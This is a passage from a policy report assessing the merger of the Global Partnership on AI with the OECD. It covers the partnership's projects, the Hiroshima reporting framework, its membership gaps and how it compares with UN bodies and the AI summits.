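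The second paper, *Agentic AI in organisations*, looks at organisations that use these systems. The Tokyo centre collected case studies by interviewing companies and other bodies in several countries, and its secretary general, Yuko Harayama, presented the results to the June 2026 Plenary. The OECD published the paper that September, according to NICT's *Agentic AI Project*.

Members discussed a draft of the first paper at the November 2025 Plenary, more than 190 experts attended a workshop on it, and 16 national delegations contributed comments. Three of these delegations were from outside the OECD: Brazil, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which was only then joining GPAI. The paper's reference number belongs to GPAI's own document series and marks it as final, so the Plenary probably approved the text, as the concept note requires, though the public accounts mention only a discussion.

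The OECD would probably have written something similar without the merger. It already had experience classifying AI and an official definition of an AI system, which Aranda and Sugimoto used as their framework. The interviews seem less likely to have happened without GPAI, because they depended on Japanese money and a centre that came from GPAI's side. PPC Land recommends the definitions to advertisers who want to question vendors about "agentic" products. There is little public evidence so far that governments use them.

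### Reporting on the Hiroshima code

The Hiroshima reporting framework grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Through that process, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs the framework. Organisations submit reports on how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes them so that outsiders can see who follows the code and compare developers' practices.

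The first reports from nineteen organisations were published in 2025. The OECD analysed them and, after feedback from participants, released a second version of the reporting framework in 2026, with a simpler procedure meant to attract smaller companies. It has started to publish findings from the new round. *Inside AI risk management* came first and covers risk management in general. *Governing agentic AI* then looked at how the reporting organisations control AI agents.

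Some companies see a commercial benefit in reporting. In a post on the OECD's website, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce presents the framework as a way to stand out from competitors and reduce the fragmentation of AI rules. Its enthusiasm is a good sign for participation but weaker evidence of safety, because companies write their own reports and a developer with something to hide can decline to submit one. The framework is useful mainly because companies answer the same questions in public, which makes gaps and evasions easier to spot.

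GPAI can take little credit for creating the Hiroshima framework. The code came from the G7, whose countries all belong to the OECD, and the OECD had already worked for the Hiroshima process in 2023, when it surveyed the risks and opportunities of generative AI. The process also has its own forum for a wider circle of countries, the Friends Group, which drew 190 participants to its meeting in Tokyo in March 2026. GPAI's ministers now count the framework among their key projects, but there is no public record of the Plenary approving it, and the OECD would almost certainly have run it without the merger. GPAI may still help to recruit organisations from countries outside the G7.

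### A toolkit for governments, and older tools

The AI Policy Toolkit is for governments that are still working out an AI policy. According to the OECD, officials use it to map their country's existing policies, choose priorities and find examples from elsewhere. It also includes guidance for sectors such as agriculture, education and healthcare, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. While developing it, the OECD found that good policy depends heavily on a country's institutions and level of digital development, but that countries often need to work together on the risks of advanced AI and on the representation of their languages and cultures.

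The toolkit is also intended for countries outside GPAI. In March 2026, the Japanese and British governments supported a workshop that introduced it to officials from Southeast Asia, and the Tokyo centre gave a talk there about GPAI (NICT, 2026). The workshop is better evidence of outreach than a ministerial promise, but it does not show that any country changed its policy.

The toolkit's connection to GPAI is looser than the co-chairs' summary suggests. Digital Watch and NICT both call it the OECD's toolkit. The contributors Digital Watch names include six OECD countries (Costa Rica, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom), the EU, the French Development Agency and the Inter-American Development Bank. India, Brazil and Senegal, whose experience should be especially relevant, are not among them, though the list may be incomplete. The toolkit seems to be newer than the merger.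 There is no public record of a Plenary vote on it, but the concept note may not have required one, since members need only have a chance to comment on a new database. The OECD could have built the toolkit alone, since it routinely advises governments on policy. GPAI gives it a reason to consider non-member countries and a way to reach them.

The merger contributed even less to the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, because the OECD had begun this work before July 2024. The monitor tracks events around the world in which AI caused or could have caused harm, and governments and researchers can use it to see which kinds of failure recur. Slovakia included it in the programme for the Bratislava summit next to a GPAI project on the safety of generative AI, an example of how members now present the two bodies' work as a single portfolio.

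### The three centres

The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo are still nationally funded and have kept their own programme. In *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop*, the OECD says that GPAI's official projects produce policy work that governments can agree on, while the centres experiment with practical applications in "GPAI-associated" projects. Members can supply examples for the centres' projects, test the resulting tools or propose new projects.

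The Tokyo centre's activities are the best documented, because NICT reports on them regularly. The centre led SAFE, a project on the safety and assurance of generative AI, and gave the first Plenary an interim report. It also runs Student Communities, a project to involve young people in international discussions about AI. The co-chairs' summary from New Delhi credits the three centres collectively with pilot projects, competitions and work with young people, but gives no figures for how many people took part or adopted the results.

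The centres' main joint activity is an annual innovation workshop, where experts and officials turn shared problems into project proposals. At the Tokyo workshop in May 2025, 12 groups worked on four themes, including multilingual and multicultural AI. By November, the Secretariat had included a project on that subject in its proposals to members for 2026, as a GPAI-associated project outside the official programme.

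The centres held the 2026 workshop in Rio de Janeiro, the first time it had taken place outside their own cities. Participants discussed public understanding of AI, co-operation between systems of AI governance, local knowledge in scientific discovery, and cultural diversity in the training of AI systems, according to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026). A vice-minister from Brazil's science ministry and the consuls-general of the three countries that fund the centres spoke at the opening. Task forces are to develop the proposals into concept notes for possible inclusion in the 2027 work programme.

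## Did the merger strengthen international AI governance?

Few people outside the OECD and its member governments have assessed the merger. Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director, made the fullest case for it in a Brookings essay of September 2024. Kerry (2024), who also writes for Brookings, praised it in passing while criticising a UN plan for AI in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*. Natorski (2025) gave it a few lines in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He works at Maastricht University and a UN research institute, so he has no obvious stake in the OECD, but he took his account of GPAI's troubles from Wyckoff.

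Neither former GPAI experts nor researchers in India and other non-OECD members seem to have published an assessment of the merger. The objections to it are therefore based mostly on the partnership's own rules and wider debates about AI governance, rather than on the work of critics who have studied GPAI.

### What Wyckoff predicted

Wyckoff expected the merger to give GPAI steadier funding, with enough flexibility for staff to take on new work quickly. This was his safest prediction because it follows almost directly from the funding rules.

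He also expected GPAI's work to have "a direct channel" into the OECD's policy recommendations. AIGO, the OECD's working party on AI, supports the OECD's digital policy committee. If AIGO's delegates also represented their countries in GPAI, they could carry the experts' findings into the texts that OECD governments adopt. The OECD had used experts in this way before. According to Natorski, an informal group of experts drafted material for the 2019 AI Recommendation, and government committees then developed and adopted the text. But the OECD last revised the Recommendation in May 2024, two months before the merger, so GPAI's experts have not yet influenced it through the new channel.

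Finally, Wyckoff predicted that the merged body would be diverse enough to escape the charge of exclusiveness but "small enough to be agile and get things done". The early record gives little support to the claim about agility. Members failed to approve their first work programme on time, and their ministers did not meet for more than 14 months. Consensus among more than 40 governments is also harder to reach than a two-thirds vote among 29.

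### Why reuse an existing body?

Wyckoff's wider argument depends on the concept of a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with the same problem, none of them in charge of the others. The political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources. For AI, the complex includes the OECD, the G7, several UN agencies and the international AI summits. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that mapped more than 100 such institutions and found that they were concentrated in Europe and differed only slightly in what they do.

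In a regime complex, an idea can spread without a world authority to impose it. G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017 helped produce the OECD AI Principles of 2019. The G20, which includes China, India and Russia, then based its own principles on them, and GPAI adopted them as its foundation. Each group acted when its members were ready. Kerry adds that AI is poorly suited to central control because it changes quickly and only a small group of experts can see most of the data about it. Climate scientists, by contrast, have a vast public record of observations.

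A new international AI governance institution has to find money, staff, members and work that nobody else is doing. GPAI had struggled with most of this for four years. An established body already has these, and other institutions already use its work. Wyckoff therefore advised the UN to reuse an existing body with a good record instead of creating a new one.

Harris and Deb (2024) gave the opposite advice in the same month in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. They wanted charitable foundations to pay for a new institution immediately, because governments were moving too slowly and AI companies could leave countries with strict rules. Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he was recommending a larger role for his own sector. Foundation money might have helped the new body avoid GPAI's funding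 troubles. But the body would still have needed governments to act on its work, and GPAI's experts had found that difficult to achieve even though GPAI's members were governments.

The idea of a regime complex only partly supports the merger. It explains why a struggling newcomer might move into an established organisation. But people who favour regime complexes also value having many separate forums, since rival forums can try different approaches, and the merger left one fewer. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature". The loss was probably small, though. By Wyckoff's account, the old GPAI had produced little that governments used, and its national centres can still experiment outside the official programme.

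### The governments' reasons

Member governments gave brief and mostly general reasons for supporting the merger. Australia's Department of Industry hoped to learn from GPAI's and the OECD's experts to inform the country's AI policy. This modest but practical aim would matter more to a government with few AI specialists of its own. The OECD gave a broader reason in *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the merger as a response to AI initiatives that might overlap or conflict.

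Slovenia, another founding member, welcomed the "important bridges" between research and policy, according to GOV.SI's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI*. Parts of the Slovenian text match the OECD (2024) announcement word for word, so the text is weak evidence of what Slovenia's officials thought. The phrase "important bridges" reappeared in the summary that GPAI's co-chairs published in February 2026, so ministers were praising the merger in the same words governments had used to promote it.

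### Who is still outside?

Most of the world's countries do not belong to GPAI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted how many countries took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven were GPAI, the OECD AI Principles, the G20's principles, a G7 statement, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits, and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its group for Western Europe and others.

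The merger did not reduce this number. All 16 countries that it brought into GPAI had already signed up to the OECD AI Principles, so none of them was among the 118. The two countries that joined in 2026 were not among them either, because Malta had also accepted the principles and Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20. Senegal is still GPAI's only African member, although GPAI's ministers had promised in the New Delhi Declaration to pursue a diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists Egypt, Peru and Uruguay among the countries that follow the principles without belonging to the OECD, so they would be natural recruits.

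Kerry, who had seen a leaked draft of the UN report, gave the best reply to its count. He thought it reasonable for the G7 countries to lead because AI was most advanced there and they had the means to act. Small groups of like-minded countries had also moved faster than the UN's 193 members could. He argued that the count understated developing countries' involvement, since 19 countries of the Global South took part in the OECD, GPAI, the Hiroshima Friends Group or the Bletchley summit.

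Kerry's list shows that these countries had some contact with the main initiatives, but that is much less than having a vote. Nine of the 19, including Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, are still outside GPAI. His point about speed is weaker for GPAI than in general, because GPAI started slowly.

However, poorer countries may need AI capability more than votes. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that inclusion should mean providing countries with this capability rather than a role in decisions, and they recommend a new fund to do so. GPAI offers advice, data and contacts, but its budget is far too small to provide much computing power or training. The Fudan proposal concerns AI governance in general and is not a criticism of the merger.

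Some of GPAI's founders wanted China left out. Wyckoff writes that the United States joined partly to create a coalition that would isolate China. In July 2025, China proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They classed GPAI as "values-gated" because countries join by declaring shared democratic values, whereas WAICO would be open to any sovereign state and focus on economic development.

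Their classification of GPAI relies on its founding statement of 2020, but the entry conditions adopted since the merger still refer to human rights. Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that members apply those conditions loosely. GPAI was also much better organised than its potential rival, WAICO, which was still only a proposal in June 2026. Guey and colleagues gave GPAI four points out of five for features such as a secretariat, budget and voting rules, and gave WAICO one.

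Defenders of GPAI can reply that like-minded governments reach agreement more easily and write clearer texts. This helps with shared definitions and policy advice, but much less with the dangers of the most advanced AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China. GPAI's members include the United States but not China.

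### Experts without an independent panel

The merger gave GPAI's experts a way to reach officials, but it did not create the independent panel, modelled on the IPCC, that Canada and France had first planned. Governments control the official results because every member must agree before a report is published. If experts found one member's AI policy harmful, they would need that member's agreement to publish the finding. No published critic seems to have made this argument against the merger, but it follows from the rules.

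The best reply is that the experts lost the hope of gaining power, not power they already had. In the old GPAI, ministers' representatives already approved each project, and the rules kept experts out of high-level policy. Natorski found the same pattern across international AI bodies, which consult companies, researchers and campaigners, while governments set the agenda, negotiate the text and decide how to carry it out.

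OECD staff draft most of GPAI's reports, whereas scientists write the IPCC's, although even there governments approve the summaries line by line. GPAI's experts keep some freedom because they can publish under the separate brand without members' approval, but these publications have less official weight.

The UN has since created a body closer to the original plan, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, their findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired GPAI's first group on responsible AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

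The UN panel still depends on governments in other ways. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientists need freedom from political pressure, but that governments will use their findings only if the work takes account of political realities. The UN panel is better placed than GPAI to report findings that governments dislike, but less well placed to get their attention.

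### Advice that binds nobody

The merger did not give GPAI the power to compel governments or companies to act. Its members can still ignore its reports, and the OECD Recommendation underlying the partnership is not legally binding.

Non-binding texts can gain legal force when other institutions copy them. Kerry notes that EU law and UN resolutions now include definitions the OECD developed, so companies that sell AI in Europe must follow a law that uses definitions from a body with no power to legislate. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes a weaker example, the G20's adoption of the OECD's principles, which was a political commitment and not a legal one. However, the OECD achieved all of this before the merger, and GPAI has not yet produced a text that others have copied in this way.

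With binding powers, GPAI would probably have lost the United States, its most important member, which had insisted on keeping it out of policymaking. Michael Kratsios, who had defended the American decision to join GPAI, led the US delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States explicitly rejected global governance of AI at the summit, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The United States remains a member of GPAI. Countries that want binding rules can pursue them elsewhere, such as through the Council of Europe's AI convention, but those rules apply only to governments that accept them.

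### One overlap fewer

The merger ended the duplication between two secretariats within the OECD. Global Partners Digital (2023), a civil society group, had cited the OECD's role as GPAI's secretariat as an example of overlap between AI initiatives. But AIGO still meets separately from GPAI's Plenary, so some duplication remains.

The number of international AI governance initiatives outside the OECD has grown. By June 2025, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, listed GPAI alongside AI initiatives by the African Union, the BRICS countries, the Commonwealth and many others. The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed, as did China's plans for WAICO. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, describes AI rules as "fracturing along geopolitical fault lines". The merger probably could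 not have prevented this, because the two bodies had largely the same members.

Supporters of regime complexes would answer that overlap does little harm if the institutions can use each other's work. At the UN's first Global Dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica, which belongs to both the OECD and GPAI, proposed basic compatibility between national AI rules by 2027. Chatham House suggests that this could include shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible systems for reporting incidents. The OECD has worked on all of these for years, so GPAI could contribute. But Chatham House's article mentions neither the OECD nor GPAI, which suggests that GPAI is not yet an obvious partner for people working on the problem.

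### GPAI, the UN and the AI summits

The main international forums now differ considerably in who takes part and what they can do.

| Forum | Who takes part | Who runs it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | 46 countries and the EU | OECD staff | Publish reports and advice that all members approve |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | UN digital office, with ITU and UNESCO staff | Publish an annual assessment, without prescribing policy |
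| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, with other stakeholders | UN staff and two co-chairs | Discuss policy and publish a summary |
| AI summits | Countries the host invites, more than 100 in 2026 | Each host government | Issue voluntary declarations and attract company pledges |

None of these forums can impose rules on a country. The Global Dialogue has by far the widest membership, but it meets for only two days a year. Unlike GPAI's meetings, the summits attract heads of government and the leaders of AI companies, but their agenda depends heavily on the host. IAPS found that the New Delhi declaration did not mention the most advanced AI, which had been the main subject at Bletchley. GPAI's advantage is a permanent staff that can maintain databases and continue a project from one year to the next.

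Some of the UN's arrangements resemble those that weakened the old GPAI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires staff support for the panel and the Dialogue to come from existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions. Governments may also reconsider both bodies at a review in 2027. If Wyckoff was right that uncertain funding caused GPAI to lose its staff and early momentum, the UN bodies face a similar risk.

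The UN's advisory body had wanted the new panel to work with the OECD and GPAI rather than replace them. The resolution that created the panel mentions neither, so any co-operation depends on the people involved. In November 2026, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, urged the Dialogue's new co-chairs to use the panel's findings in planning their 2027 meeting. GPAI's members will discuss their own 2027 projects at this month's Plenary.
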